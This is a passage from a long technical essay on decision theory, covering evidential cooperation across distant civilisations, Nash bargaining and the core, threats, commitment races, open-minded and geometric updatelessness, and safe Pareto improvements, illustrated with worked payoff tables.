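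Suppose a participant thinks the probability that each of the others replies C is higher by d if she replies C herself. Replying C then raises her expected payoff from the others by $38d and costs her $5, so under EDT she replies C if d is above 5/38, or about 0.13. With a million other participants, d would only have to exceed 0.0000025. The size of the universe therefore matters to the argument, because a very weak correlation is enough if it holds with enough agents.

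To apply the game to distant civilisations, Oesterheld needs several premises:

1. The universe is large enough to contain many agents whom we can never affect, some of whom think about problems like this one as we do.
2. One such agent's decision is evidence about what the others decide, and a rational agent takes this evidence into account.
3. These agents have different values.
4. They judge acts by their consequences, including consequences in places they will never see.
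5. Each can sometimes do a lot for the others' values at little cost to her own, and can find out enough about those values to do so.

If all this is true, an agent who takes the others' values into account can expect more of them to take hers into account, and everyone may end up better off.

The first premise doesn't depend on any particular theory of physics. Oesterheld uses "multiverse" for anything that contains enough agents, including ordinary space if it is infinite. The second premise raises the old dispute about Newcomb's problem, but here it must hold between agents with different values. If an agent's choice were evidence only about those who share her values, cooperating would mean that all of them served other agents' goals and nobody served theirs. For the fifth premise, Oesterheld suggests studying how biological and cultural evolution shape values, which gives at least weak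 evidence about what distant agents want.

The argument so far doesn't determine how much each agent should do for each of the others. Oesterheld proposes that each agent make decisions in her own part of the universe using a new utility function, a weighted sum of the utility functions of all the agents who reason this way. The weights are set so that everyone would gain equally if everyone adopted it. Utilities have no common unit, so comparing gains requires putting them on one scale. One of his suggestions is to rescale the utility functions so that they all have the same variance, a measure of how widely a function's values spread.

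### The double decrease

In 2017 Stuart Armstrong, who had developed anthropic decision theory, wrote a series of posts that begins with *Acausal trade*. He imagines agents in separate rooms. Each exists only with some probability, acts only in her own room, and may give up some of her utility to raise the utility of agents in other rooms.

Armstrong sets aside infinite universes and the problem of comparing utilities, and counts a deal as fair if both sides gain the same amount. He also excludes deals that agents might have made before they knew who they would be, because such deals could lead everyone to maximise a single universal utility function and oblige agents to serve values that nobody holds.

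In his simplest case, each of two agents finds it harder and harder to help the other. Once she has raised the other's utility by x, each further unit lowers her own by x, so the whole increase of x lowers her own by x²/2. If both certainly exist, each raises the other's utility by 1 and lowers her own by 1/2, so each has a net gain of 1/2.

Now suppose each thinks the other exists with probability q. Help is then worth giving only until its marginal cost reaches q. Each agent raises the other's utility by q at a cost of q²/2, and receives q in return with probability q. Her expected gain is

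q · q − q²/2 = q²/2.

If q is 1/2, the expected gain is 1/8, a quarter of what it was under certainty. Armstrong calls this a double decrease, because each agent is less likely to have a partner and any partner she does have does less for her.

With n partners who certainly exist, each agent gains n/2, so having fewer partners reduces the gain only in proportion to n and doesn't produce the same effect by itself. Armstrong notes that the gain would fall faster if agents gave up less by helping several others at once than by helping them one at a time.

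### Types and beliefs

Treutlein's model of distant civilisations generalises these ideas to n players of various types. As before, P(s | t) is the probability that a player of type t assigns to another player being of type s. The player updates on her own type, which she can treat as evidence of what civilisations are like, so she may assign the highest probability to that type.

In the model's Nash equilibrium, everyone serves only her own values. To see whether a compromise is better, let gₛₜ be the change it makes in how much a player of type s contributes to the values of type t. A player of type t gains if

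gₜₜ + (n − 1) Σₛ P(s | t) · gₛₜ > 0.

The first term is what she gives up at home, so it is normally negative, but it hardly matters when there are many players. Her main loss then comes from the sacrifices that players of her own type make elsewhere, and she has to weigh this loss against what the other types do for her.

In the two-type dilemma introduced earlier, each player produces either 2 units for each type or 3 for her own type alone. If the types are equally likely and there are k other players, universal cooperation is worth 2 + 2k to her and universal defection is worth 3 + 1.5k, so even perfectly correlated players gain from cooperating only if k is greater than 2.

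More generally, let p be the probability she gives to another player being of her own type. Defection is worth 3 + 3pk, and cooperation is better when k(2 − 3p) is greater than 1. At p = 0.6 she needs more than five others, and at p = 0.65 more than twenty. If p is 2/3 or more, no number of others is enough, because too many of them would already be working for her values without a compromise.

Treutlein also allowed for players who don't reason in this way. He divided each type into cooperators, whose choices depend on one another, and everyone else, whose choices are independent of theirs. Mathematically, this only changes the weights on the types, which the model could already represent as a difference in beliefs.

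The change in weights can still decide whether players have anything to gain. With two equally common types and many players, the dilemma offers no gain if those who share a player's values are at least twice as likely to be cooperators as those who don't. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) sketched a model in which agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values.

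### Why everyone needs the same weights

An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. Treutlein showed that players can generally reach such an outcome only if they all maximise the same weighted sum of utility functions.

Suppose one civilisation can produce 3 more units of relief from suffering by giving up 1 unit of art, while another can exchange them one for one. If the first makes that trade and the second gives up 2 units of relief for 2 of art, together they gain 1 unit of each. A civilisation that maximises a weighted sum stops shifting production when its rate of exchange matches its weights, so civilisations with different weights stop at different rates and miss gains of this kind. The proof assumes that options vary smoothly. If they come in steps, slightly different weights may lead to the same choice.

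A theorem of Harsanyi's also supports weighted sums. If a compromise ranks one option at least as high as another whenever the first is at least as good for everyone, the compromise must be a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. The theorem does not determine the weights.

Rescaling by variance would fix them. *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a discussion of Oesterheld's multiverse-wide superrationality, gives a reason to do this. Some values are hard to benefit, and rescaling compensates for that, so people who hold those values should have a reason to join. But Treutlein found a game in which rescaling gives one player a reason to stay out.

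| | Second player chooses A | Second player chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **First player chooses A** | 0, 0 | −3, −1 |
| **First player chooses B** | −1, 3 | −4, 2 |

Without a compromise, both players choose A and get 0. Their utilities have the same variance across the four outcomes, so rescaling doesn't change their relative size. The compromise is then the outcome with the largest total utility, in which the first player chooses B. She gets −1 in that outcome, so she would do better to ignore the compromise.

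No compromise could have helped the first player here, since 0 is already her best outcome. The example therefore doesn't count against Oesterheld's aim of equal gains, but it shows that equal variance doesn't always achieve it. Treutlein thinks even an updateless agent would refuse such a deal, because she too would need to expect a gain.

### The Nash bargaining solution

Treutlein proposed choosing the outcome directly and then working out which weights lead to it. He used bargaining theory, in which players choose from a set of possible outcomes, and a disagreement point specifies what each gets if they reach no agreement. The solution that John Nash published in 1950 is the outcome that maximises the product of the players' gains,

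(x₁ − d₁)(x₂ − d₂) … (xₙ − dₙ),

where xᵢ is a player's payoff under the agreement and dᵢ is her payoff without one. Nobody can lose by agreeing. The solution also doesn't require a common unit of utility. If we doubled one player's numbers, every product would double, and the same outcome would still come first.

In one of Treutlein's examples, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Alice's utility is the total number of units spent on her values. Bob's values have diminishing returns, so he gets √(2m) when either agent spends m units on them. If each spends only on their own values, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.16. In the Nash solution, each spends about 1.85 units on Bob's values and the rest on Alice's, which gives Alice about 11.3 and Bob about 3.85. Bob spends most of his resources on Alice's values, but he still gains because the first units she spends on his values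 add far more to his utility than the last units he would have spent on them himself.

Treutlein models ECL as bargaining, even though nobody makes offers, because the agents need some way to settle on one compromise. He argues that an agent's choice of rule for doing this is evidence about the others' choices only if the rule is simple enough for them to find too. He hopes the Nash solution can be a Schelling point, an option that people choose without communicating because it stands out.

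He supports this with several results from economics. The Nash solution is the only rule that is Pareto optimal, doesn't depend on the players' names or the scales of their utilities, and satisfies one further condition, for example that removing options nobody would have agreed on doesn't change the result. In a model where two players take turns making offers and the talks may break down each round, their agreement also approaches the Nash solution as the chance of breakdown approaches zero.

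The main alternative to the Nash solution is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives every player the same fraction of the most she could gain. Treutlein objects that it treats two players with identical values as if they were one. If three players divide a surplus and two of them have the same utility function, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives half the surplus to the values those two share and half to the third player's, while the Nash solution gives the shared values two thirds.

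Treutlein also searched Google Scholar and found more than ten times as many papers on non-cooperative models for the Nash solution as for its rival. He admits that Nash's fame and the earlier publication of his solution may explain this. The count is also weak evidence about what civilisations elsewhere would choose, because humans wrote all of those papers.

Players who choose the same solution might still fail to reach it, because it specifies their total payoffs but not their actions. Suppose two players each have 1 unit to allocate, and the solution gives each of them 1. They reach it if both split their units equally or if each gives everything to the other, but not if one gives hers away while the other splits his. Treutlein expects such failures to be rare, because they can't happen when the set of possible payoffs has a strictly curved boundary.

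### How fast the gains disappear

How much players lose by doubting that they have partners depends on how quickly returns diminish. Treutlein compared cases with two types, equal resources and many players. Let q be the probability that each player gives to another player being of the other type, and let p = 1 − q. If utility is the square root of the resources spent, the Nash solution increases her payoff by the proportion

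√(p² + q²)/p − 1.

When q is small, this is close to q²/2, the same double decrease that Armstrong found. If utility is the logarithm of the resources, and r is the amount available, the proportion is approximately

(p log(pr) + q log(qr))/(p log r) − 1,

as long as q is at least 1/r. Below that, there is nothing to trade.

| Chance that another player has the other type | Square root | Logarithm, r = 100 | Logarithm, r = 1 billion |
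|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| **25%** | 5.4% | 17% | 30% |
| **10%** | 0.6% | 3.3% | 9.4% |

The percentages depend on the zero point of each utility scale, so the fall within a column is more informative than the differences between columns. From the top row to the bottom, the gain falls by a factor of almost 70 with square roots, but about 10 with logarithms and a billion units.

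The logarithmic case follows Eric Drexler's idea of a "Paretotopia" (2019), in which resources are so plentiful that reaching some agreement matters far more than how the parties divide the gains. Whether this describes distant civilisations depends on what they value. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible may have almost constant returns to resources, and would then gain little from spreading them across different values.

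The model also assumes many more players than types. If every civilisation had its own values, adding players would also add types, and any one type might remain as rare as before. A player's own sacrifice at home would then still matter. Treutlein left this case open, along with the case in which players start from different priors.

### Partners who are not alike

In these examples, the two types are symmetric. Suppose instead that three quarters of the players in the two-type dilemma are of one type, and that there are so many players that each can ignore what she gives up locally. If everyone cooperates, a player of either type gets an average of 2 from each other player. If everyone defects, the average is 2.25 for the common type and 0.75 for the rare type. The common type therefore has no reason to accept full cooperation.

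Both can still gain from an unequal deal. If the rare type always cooperates and the common type cooperates a fraction c of the time, their average gains from each other player are

- common type: 0.5 − 0.75c;
- rare type: 1.5c − 0.25.

Both gains are positive when c is between 1/6 and 2/3, and maximising their product gives c ≈ 0.42. But in 1972 Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten argued for raising each type's gain to the power of that type's prior probability before multiplying, because otherwise dividing one type into two identical ones could change the solution. With these weights, c ≈ 0.29, so two agents who both favour Nash's solution may still disagree about how much the common type owes.

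Here the agents must also be similar in following the same rule, which gives each type its part. A player of the common type who cooperates 29% of the time can't infer that players of the rare type do the same, since they are supposed to always cooperate. *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* makes this point about differences in knowledge, resources and expertise, and argues that such differences make cooperation messy but don't rule it out.

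It also warns that agents may be wrong about which rule they are following. Someone with popular values might adopt the rough rule of doing whatever benefits the most value systems, and expect others to do the same. Someone with unusual values might take special care of neglected values and expect the same care in return. Each has chosen a rule that suits her own position, so neither choice is much evidence about what agents in other positions will do.

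Lukas Finnveden also wrote about unequal cases in *Asymmetric ECL with Evidence* (2023), which the Center on Long-Term Risk lists in its *Overview* of research on ECL.

### Groups that do better alone

Bargaining models usually allow only two results, an agreement among everyone or no agreement. In ECL, some players could also compromise among themselves and leave out the rest. An outcome is in the *core* of a game if no group could make all its members better off by acting on its own.

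Treutlein gave an example in which the Nash solution is outside the core. The table shows what each player's options contribute to players 1, 2 and 3, in that order.

| | Serve herself | Serve players 1 and 2 | Serve everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | 3, 0, 0 | 2.5, 2.5, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
| **Player 2** | 0, 3, 0 | 2.5, 2.5, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
| **Player 3** | 0, 0, 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | – |

If each player serves only herself, each gets 3. With this as the disagreement point, the Nash solution is (4.33, 4.33, 5.67). Players 1 and 2 serve everyone two thirds of the time and each other the rest, while player 3 serves only herself and gains twice as much as either of them. But players 1 and 2 can get 5 each by serving only each other, so they have a reason to leave her out. This gives (5, 5, 3), which is in the core.

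This complicates Oesterheld's claim that agents have reason to help those who can never help them back. If players 1 and 2 can correlate on a rule that excludes player 3, they do better by following it.

In a second game, cooperation between two players harms the third.

| | Serve herself | Serve players 1 and 2 | Serve everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | 5, 0, 5 | 4, 4, 0 | 3, 3, 6 |
| **Player 2** | 0, 5, 5 | 4, 4, 0 | 3, 3, 6 |
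| **Player 3** | 0, 0, 5 | 0, 0, 0 | – |

If everyone serves herself, the payoffs are (5, 5, 15), because player 3 happens to benefit from what the other two want individually. If players 1 and 2 serve everyone, all three do better, with payoffs of (6, 6, 17). But players 1 and 2 can get 8 each by serving only each other, which leaves player 3 with 5.

Suppose players outside a group keep serving themselves, as in the Nash equilibrium. Player 3 can then count on 15 by acting alone, and players 1 and 2 can count on 8 each by working together. A stable outcome would have to give players 1 and 2 at least 8 each and player 3 at least 15, which is impossible, so the core is empty. No agreement that leaves everyone at least as well off as in the Nash equilibrium is stable.

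Treutlein also proved that the core is never empty if each player's utility is again a sum of separate contributions and a group that leaves must prepare for the worst that the others might do, short of threats. The others may form any groups they like and choose any compromise that is Pareto optimal for their own group. In the second game, player 3 must allow for players 1 and 2 serving only each other, so she can count on only 5, and (8, 8, 5) is stable. Player 3 is still much worse off with this outcome than if nobody had discovered ECL.

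### What happens without an agreement

Both games show how much depends on the disagreement point. Agents who never communicate can't break off talks, so it isn't clear what "no agreement" means for them. The Nash equilibrium is a natural candidate because it is what the players would do if their choices were independent. But it can rule out every stable agreement, as the second game shows.

Treutlein suggested setting the disagreement point at the most each player could get alone if the others responded as in his theorem, and he expected this to make the Nash solution stable. This fails in his first game, where each player's disagreement payoff is again 3. The solution is therefore still (4.33, 4.33, 5.67), and players 1 and 2 still prefer to leave. A disagreement point in the core would work, because any outcome at least as good for everyone would also be in the core, but the players would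 have to agree on that point before they could start bargaining.

Nash proposed another disagreement point in 1953. Each player first chooses what she would do without an agreement, to improve the agreement she eventually gets. A player can then benefit from threatening an act that would hurt both sides, as in another of Treutlein's examples.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects | Column harms |
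|---|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

If both players defect when they disagree, the Nash solution is (4, 4). If the column player can instead commit to harming the row player when they disagree, the disagreement point becomes (−3, 2) and the Nash solution becomes (2.5, 4.75). Carrying out the threat would lower his payoff by 1 and hers by 6. The threat leaves her worse off than if neither had ever thought of bargaining.

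Treutlein proved that this solution is also a dependency equilibrium. The row player accepts 2.5 if she believes that refusing would be evidence that the other player harms her. As in the other cases, the definition allows any belief about what the other player does alongside an act that nobody performs, so it can't exclude threats.

There are other reasons to exclude threats. A threat works only if the person making it can commit to doing something she would rather not do, and a rational agent might have a policy of never giving in. In ECL, nobody sends threats. Treutlein therefore thinks they should matter even less there than in ordinary bargaining, but he leaves the question open. If imagined bargaining helps distant agents find a compromise, imagined threats could affect the terms.

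Treutlein points to the ROSE value, which a LessWrong contributor called Diffractor introduced in 2022 in work on bargaining that resists threats. Treutlein had done most of his work in 2018 and didn't analyse it. A rule of this kind should prevent the column player from profiting just because he is able to do harm. But to be useful for ECL, it would also have to be a rule that distant agents find independently. By Treutlein's own standard, that requirement is harder for a recent proposal to meet than for the product of gains, which Nash published in 1950.

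## Commitment races and how much to update, 2010 to 2026

Predicting better can leave an agent worse off, even though agents who bargain by predicting one another would seem to need the best predictions they can get. In "agent simulates predictor", a version of Newcomb's problem that Gary Drescher and Vladimir Slepnev described around 2010, an agent misses out on the larger prize because she can predict what the predictor will do.

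The predictor in this version knows only that the agent follows UDT and has a great deal of computing power, and it reasons from those facts instead of simulating her. The agent can simulate the predictor completely, so she learns what is in the opaque box before she chooses. Once she has finished that calculation, she can't treat its result as depending on her choice. Taking both boxes therefore looks $1,000 better than taking one, and she takes both. The predictor foresees this and leaves the opaque box empty, so she gets $1,000. An agent who followed the same theory but lacked the computing power to simulate the predictor could still treat the prediction as depending on her choice. She would take only the opaque box and get $1,000,000. The human who demands $9 out of $10 from a superintelligent opponent exploits the same problem.

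*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* analyzes a formal model in which both sides search for proofs. One side uses Peano arithmetic. The other uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that Peano arithmetic is sound, but that side checks only proofs up to a certain length.

Suppose the agent is the one with ZFC. She can prove that she takes one box if and only if the predictor finds a proof that she does, so she can prove that taking one box yields $1,000,000. She can't prove that taking both yields $1,001,000. If she could, she would take both, and the predictor would find a proof of that and leave the box empty. So she takes one box and gets the million.

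With the axioms swapped, the agent can trace the predictor's limited search to its end, but her own axioms give her no reason to trust its proofs. She takes both boxes, the predictor proves that she will, and the opaque box is empty. A commenter suggested that taking both might even be right here, since she can't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent, but still found it worrying that she can prove that taking one box yields nothing and can't prove that it yields a million. In this model, the agent does well when she can trust the predictor's reasoning without having to run it.

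### Ignoring facts one could work out

One repair is for the agent to choose her policy before she runs the simulation. A UDT agent already does something similar in the counterfactual mugging, where she pays because she still uses the weights she gave heads and tails before the toss. *Logical updatelessness* extends this to mathematics. The agent evaluates policies as if she did not know certain mathematical facts, even if she could work them out or already has.

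The standard test replaces the coin with a digit of a mathematical constant, a problem that *Doubts about Updatelessness* calls counterlogical mugging. For example, the predictor might use the trillionth digit of π, with an odd digit in place of tails. An agent who thinks odd and even are equally likely has the same reason to pay as with the coin. If she first calculates that the digit is odd and updates on that, she refuses.

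An agent facing a coin flip can decide in advance what to do after each outcome, and her later self only has to follow the plan. Planning this way is harder for mathematics, because her later self will know theorems that she couldn't have listed beforehand. Scott Garrabrant, in *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem*, calls this one of the central open problems in decision theory. He sees it as a problem of delegation, in which a limited agent has to hand control to a more powerful one whose reasoning she does not understand.

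Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* has an agent choose a policy using the early prices of a logical inductor, a market whose prices are probabilities for mathematical statements. The policy determines how the agent acts on later prices. In "agent simulates predictor", the early prices leave the prediction uncertain, so the agent can still treat the prediction and its choice as correlated, and it takes one box.

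Nobody has found a satisfactory rule for how early this stage should be. A very early market has too little information to support a good choice, and a late one has already computed the prediction. An agent who ignores too much mathematics may give away resources to benefit worlds that arithmetic rules out, while one who ignores too little may miss the chance to cooperate with distant agents.

*A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* tried to do without such a cut-off. A universal inductor is roughly a logical inductor that is given no theorems. The attempt failed because it treated uncertainty about which logical theory is true as uncertainty about what computations output. An agent can be unsure about the axioms and still run the program that prints the digit. *Doubts about Updatelessness* goes further and questions whether agents can be any more updateless than policy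 selection makes them.

The problem can arise without an eccentric predictor. Suppose a woman draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to a man who then states his probability p that it is high. She loses p² dollars, and he does best by being honest. If she shows every low card, she loses nothing on those, but he infers that every hidden card is high, so she loses $1 on each high card and 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, p is always 1/2 and she always loses 25 cents. So she should hide even a low card, though showing it would save her 25 cents, to reduce what she would have lost had the card been high. Hiding a card keeps it secret only if he predicts that she would hide low cards too.

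### The race to commit

The game of Chicken makes the advantage of ignoring information much more dangerous. Each player may yield or insist.

| | Other yields | Other insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Insist** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

A player who finds out what the other will do and then chooses her best response will yield to anyone who insists. Anyone who knows this about her can commit to insisting and get 3. She would have done better to commit before finding out anything. Kokotajlo (2019) named this pressure in *The "Commitment Races" problem*. He argued that agents who choose only by expected consequences will want to commit as soon as they can, and that two of them may commit without knowing about each other's commitments, with disastrous results.

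Suppose each player either commits at once to insisting or thinks first, and two players who both think first reach a compromise worth 2 each. The decision whether to commit early then has the same payoff table as Chicken itself. If a player believes that the other commits early with probability c, her expected payoffs are

- commit at once: 3(1 − c);
- think first: 2(1 − c) + c = 2 − c.

Committing is better if c is below 1/2. Two players who both estimate c at 0.25 expect 2.25 from committing and 1.75 from thinking, so both commit and get 0.

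More thought might have warned the players, but each has a reason to put off thinking about the other. Kokotajlo compares the situation to the centipede game, in which players benefit collectively from continuing but each gains by stopping early.

Who moves first in a commitment race depends on how much each agent has learned about the other when she commits, not on clock time. If two civilisations arise a billion years apart, the later one can still commit before it thinks about the earlier one. If the earlier one then predicts this and adapts, the later one has won the race. But the earlier one can also commit before it thinks about the later one, in which case each has moved first in its own sequence of thoughts. No signal has to pass between them, so neither distance nor a head start protects either one. For agents so far apart, a clash might mean that each refuses to help the other's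 values, or uses its own resources to frustrate them.

Becoming updateless amounts to making many commitments at once. Kokotajlo recalls resolving to be updateless when he first heard of the idea, and he was later glad he had been unable to bind himself.

Commitments can cause trouble even when they don't involve greedy demands. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullying. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. If two of three players share the same values, those two could together demand two thirds of the surplus under the Nash solution, while the third demands half under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Their demands would add up to 7/6 of the surplus.

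Kokotajlo answers the objection that capable agents would foresee this by arguing that the pressure acts on them early, before they are wise enough to resist it. Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He replies that people find it hard to bind themselves for life, while a program can do so by altering its code. He holds these views tentatively and says he isn't certain the problem is a big one.

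*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that each side avoid simulating the other until after making its own commitment. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and kept a narrower claim, that the proposal could stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from turning into a disaster. In the calculation above, refusing to simulate the other side protects a player from manipulation but does not prevent a clash. Agents in contact with each other could also agree on a waiting period before any commitment takes effect, but this wouldn't help distant agents, who can't see one another's provisional commitments.

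### What updatelessness can't coordinate

Some participants in these discussions had expected superintelligent agents to escape such conflicts by being updateless. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argued that they were mistaken. The self who sees heads and the self who sees tails can cooperate because they share a prior that gives weight to both worlds, but two separate agents may not share one. When both players commit in the Chicken example, each does what looks best by her own prior, as UDT recommends, and both get 0.

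Soto describes a trade-off that applies to every piece of information. An agent who lets her action depend on a fact can respond better to it, but she also gives influence to anyone who can control or predict how she will respond. She can't avoid this trade-off by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use. Others can exploit that decision if it depends on what she has learned, and if it doesn't, she is being updateless.

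FDT doesn't remove the trade-off, because an FDT agent needs a prior about how computations affect one another. If that prior favours committing without further thought, the agent commits. Soto and Demski had tried to build a theory in which an agent learns logical facts over time and keeps the benefits of not updating, but they ended up leaving the choice of which facts to update on as a free parameter.

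Yudkowsky objected that Soto had misdescribed updatelessness. He argued that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because she can learn anything and then react as her past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said he had described an agent frightened of information to simplify the idea for lay readers. But he replied that the agent's past self still has to decide whether her action will depend on what she learns about the other player, and that agents with different priors will decide differently. Soto's reply seems right, because Yudkowsky's account removes the conflict between an agent's earlier and later selves but doesn't explain how two agents with different priors would come to agree.

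Another commenter proposed updating on all computations but not on observations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking. She can still cooperate in many problems like Newcomb's, though she loses out in counterlogical muggings. Soto doubted that agents would always classify information the same way, and he was more worried that others would not follow the rule. In Chicken, an agent who calculates that her opponent is committed yields and gets 1, which gives him a strong reason to commit.

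A third commenter suggested that she could instead make his commitment unprofitable. If she insists with probability z when he has committed, he expects 3(1 − z). When z is above 1/3, this is less than the 2 he could have had from a compromise. At z = 0.4, he expects 1.8 and she expects 0.6, which is 0.4 less than she would get by always yielding. This deters him only if he anticipates it and accepts her idea of a fair compromise. Soto pointed out that he might adopt a policy of punishing ideas of fairness that differ from his own.

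Soto also doubts that greater intelligence would solve the problem. A more intelligent agent will generally do better at a task of fixed difficulty, such as beating a human at Go, but not necessarily at beating a copy of itself, because the copy improves too. He thinks bargaining among equals is more like playing a copy, since agents who find better ways to cooperate may also find better ways to take a larger share.

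### Open-minded updatelessness

LessWrong's wiki entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness* covers several attempts at a compromise, in which an agent updates her probabilities only partly on the evidence. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin began with agents who have failed to think of some possibility. When such an agent becomes aware of the possibility, she works out what prior she should have had and uses it to reassess her commitments.

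Suppose a player in Chicken has imagined only opponents who would yield to a committed player, so she commits to insisting and expects a payoff of 3. Later she thinks of opponents who insist whatever happens, and decides she should have given them probability x. Insisting would then have been worth 3(1 − x), and yielding would have been worth 1 if the first kind of opponent insists against anyone who yields. So she drops the commitment if x is above 2/3. In doing so, she corrects the prior she used to choose but does not update on who her actual opponent is.

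The drawback is that opponents may deliberately draw her attention to possibilities that will make her back down. Macé and colleagues show that, when awareness can grow, no agent can in general be both unexploitable and optimal by her corrected prior, the one she now thinks she should have started with. They define one version of the theory for each property and prefer the optimal one, although others can sometimes exploit it. One reader objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. Macé and colleagues replied that, judged by the corrected prior, the agent loses nothing in expectation. That is a fair answer by her own standards, but an opponent cares only about whether she will back down.

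Demski defended a broader kind of open-mindedness in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024). He imagined a predictor who repeats the counterfactual mugging every week but always uses the result of the original coin toss. The coin landed tails, and the agent pays $100 a week forever because her prior still gives equal weight to a world where it landed heads and she receives $10,000 a week.

UDT can also prevent an agent from learning what problem she faces. Suppose her prior gives a 50% chance that she lives in Lizard World, where lizards richly reward agents whose policy is to update. On Earth, the policy of paying in a single mugging is worth $4,950. If the lizards' reward is worth more than that, she refuses to pay on Earth, as an updating agent would, even when she can see she is surrounded by humans. The worked examples in favour of UDT avoid this only because they leave such worlds out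 of the prior. But an agent who has to learn about the world needs a broad prior, which will contain many strange worlds.

Demski considers a condition called eventual learning. Let Pₙ be the agent's prior after she updates on her first n observations. At time t she follows UDT with the prior P_f(t), where f(t) grows without limit. If f grows slowly, she can be updateless about recent events while she gradually updates on older ones. She eventually stops paying for the old coin but may go on paying when the predictor tosses a new one. Demski doesn't fully endorse the condition. It weakens the agent in bargaining, since a partner who knows that her commitments expire can wait until they do. It also doesn't specify how fast f should grow.

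A defender of ordinary UDT would say that an agent who updates at all has a reason to rewrite herself so that she doesn't. Demski answered in 2024 that he knew of no theorem showing that UDT agents would leave themselves unchanged, a property called tiling. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic tiling results for several versions of UDT, which weaken Demski's answer where their conditions hold. Demski also argues, without relying on the tiling question, that we should hesitate to fix a prior forever because we don't know exactly what our own prior is or which one we would endorse on reflection.

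### Geometric UDT

Demski turned this uncertainty into a definite rule in *Geometric UDT* (2025), which treats the hypotheses in an agent's prior as parties to a bargain. Divide the prior into hypotheses H₁, H₂ and so on. Let π₀ be the policy of an agent who updates as usual, which serves as the disagreement point. The agent then chooses the policy π that maximises the product of the gains,

∏ᵢ [E(U | Hᵢ, π) − E(U | Hᵢ, π₀)],

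where E(U | Hᵢ, π) is the expected utility of the policy if Hᵢ is true. This is the Nash bargaining solution with hypotheses as the players. The comparison has to leave out policies that make any hypothesis worse off, because two losses would multiply to a positive number. In another version, each hypothesis counts in proportion to its probability. The natural way to do this is to raise its gain to the power of that probability, since merely multiplying the gain by a constant wouldn't change which policy wins.

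In Demski's main example, a machine serves human values but doesn't yet know what they are. Humans care either about rainbows or about puppies, with equal probability, and the machine can find out which within seconds. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 to humans who value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 to humans who value puppies. Both hypotheses are "nosy neighbours", meaning that each set of values also covers what the machine would have done in the other possible world.

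| Policy | If humans value rainbows | If humans value puppies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always make rainbows** | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| **Always make puppies** | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| **Make what humans turn out to value** | 100 | 90 | 95 |

A UDT machine makes rainbows even after it learns that humans want puppies. Under Geometric UDT, the last row is the disagreement point. Always making rainbows would gain 100 under one hypothesis and lose 90 under the other, so the machine rejects it. If a small amount of both rainbows and puppies were worth more than double that amount of only one, both hypotheses would gain from making a mixture in both worlds.

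A commenter replied that if all worlds really do matter equally under both hypotheses, the machine should make rainbows, because they take fewer resources to make. Demski agreed, provided the even odds describe what people want. But if the odds describe our uncertainty about what people want, and people in fact want puppies, always making rainbows is an avoidable catastrophe.

The result depends a good deal on how the prior is divided into hypotheses. In the counterfactual mugging, a hypothesis that covers both results of the toss gains $4,950 on average from paying, so the agent pays. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying costs the tails hypothesis $100 and brings it nothing, so the agent refuses unless some larger bargain makes up the loss. Demski also notes that if two hypotheses have exactly opposite values, no policy can benefit both. The product is then never above zero,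 and the rule scores a real improvement for the other hypotheses the same as the disagreement point. If every set of values in the prior has an exact opposite, no policy can benefit one hypothesis without harming another. Demski suggests bargaining only within a sufficiently large coalition of hypotheses, but that requires another rule to decide which hypotheses belong to it.

Geometric UDT also doesn't settle a race between two agents. Suppose an agent following it considers the hypothesis that her opponent in Chicken has already committed to insisting. An agent who updates would yield and get 1 in that case. Geometric UDT requires her to do at least as well, so she yields too. She avoids the clash, but an opponent who understands her rule can commit to insisting and get 3.

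### Safe Pareto improvements

A more modest approach is to make bargaining failures less harmful without trying to change how the bargaining goes. In 2021, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed safe Pareto improvements for players who let representatives, such as programs, play a game for them. The players jointly change the representatives' instructions in a way that leaves every player at least as well off however the representatives would have played, so nobody has to estimate how likely a clash is.

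Suppose the players in Chicken know a milder way to settle a clash, worth 1 to each. They tell their representatives to bargain exactly as before but to use the milder method whenever both insist. If the representatives would have clashed, each player gets 1 instead of 0, and otherwise nothing changes.

The representatives must keep treating a clash as worth 0. If they took the milder outcome into account, insisting would never be worse than yielding, and two representatives who would have compromised for 2 each might both insist and get 1 each. Oesterheld and Conitzer's guarantee therefore assumes that the representatives play games with the same strategic structure in the same way. It also requires both players to adopt the new instructions.

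Anthony DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé (2024) studied players who do have beliefs about each other and want to maximise expected utility. They used games between programs that can read one another's code. A program with a renegotiation clause first computes the default outcome. If that outcome is wasteful and the other program would also switch, they move to one that is better for both players.

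They proved that, under certain conditions on her beliefs, each player will want to include such a clause. She will also want to accept renegotiation at least as far as the lowest payoff she gets in any efficient (Pareto optimal) outcome. In Chicken, the efficient outcomes give her 3, 2 or 1, so this guarantees her at least 1. The players don't have to agree on a particular improvement beforehand.

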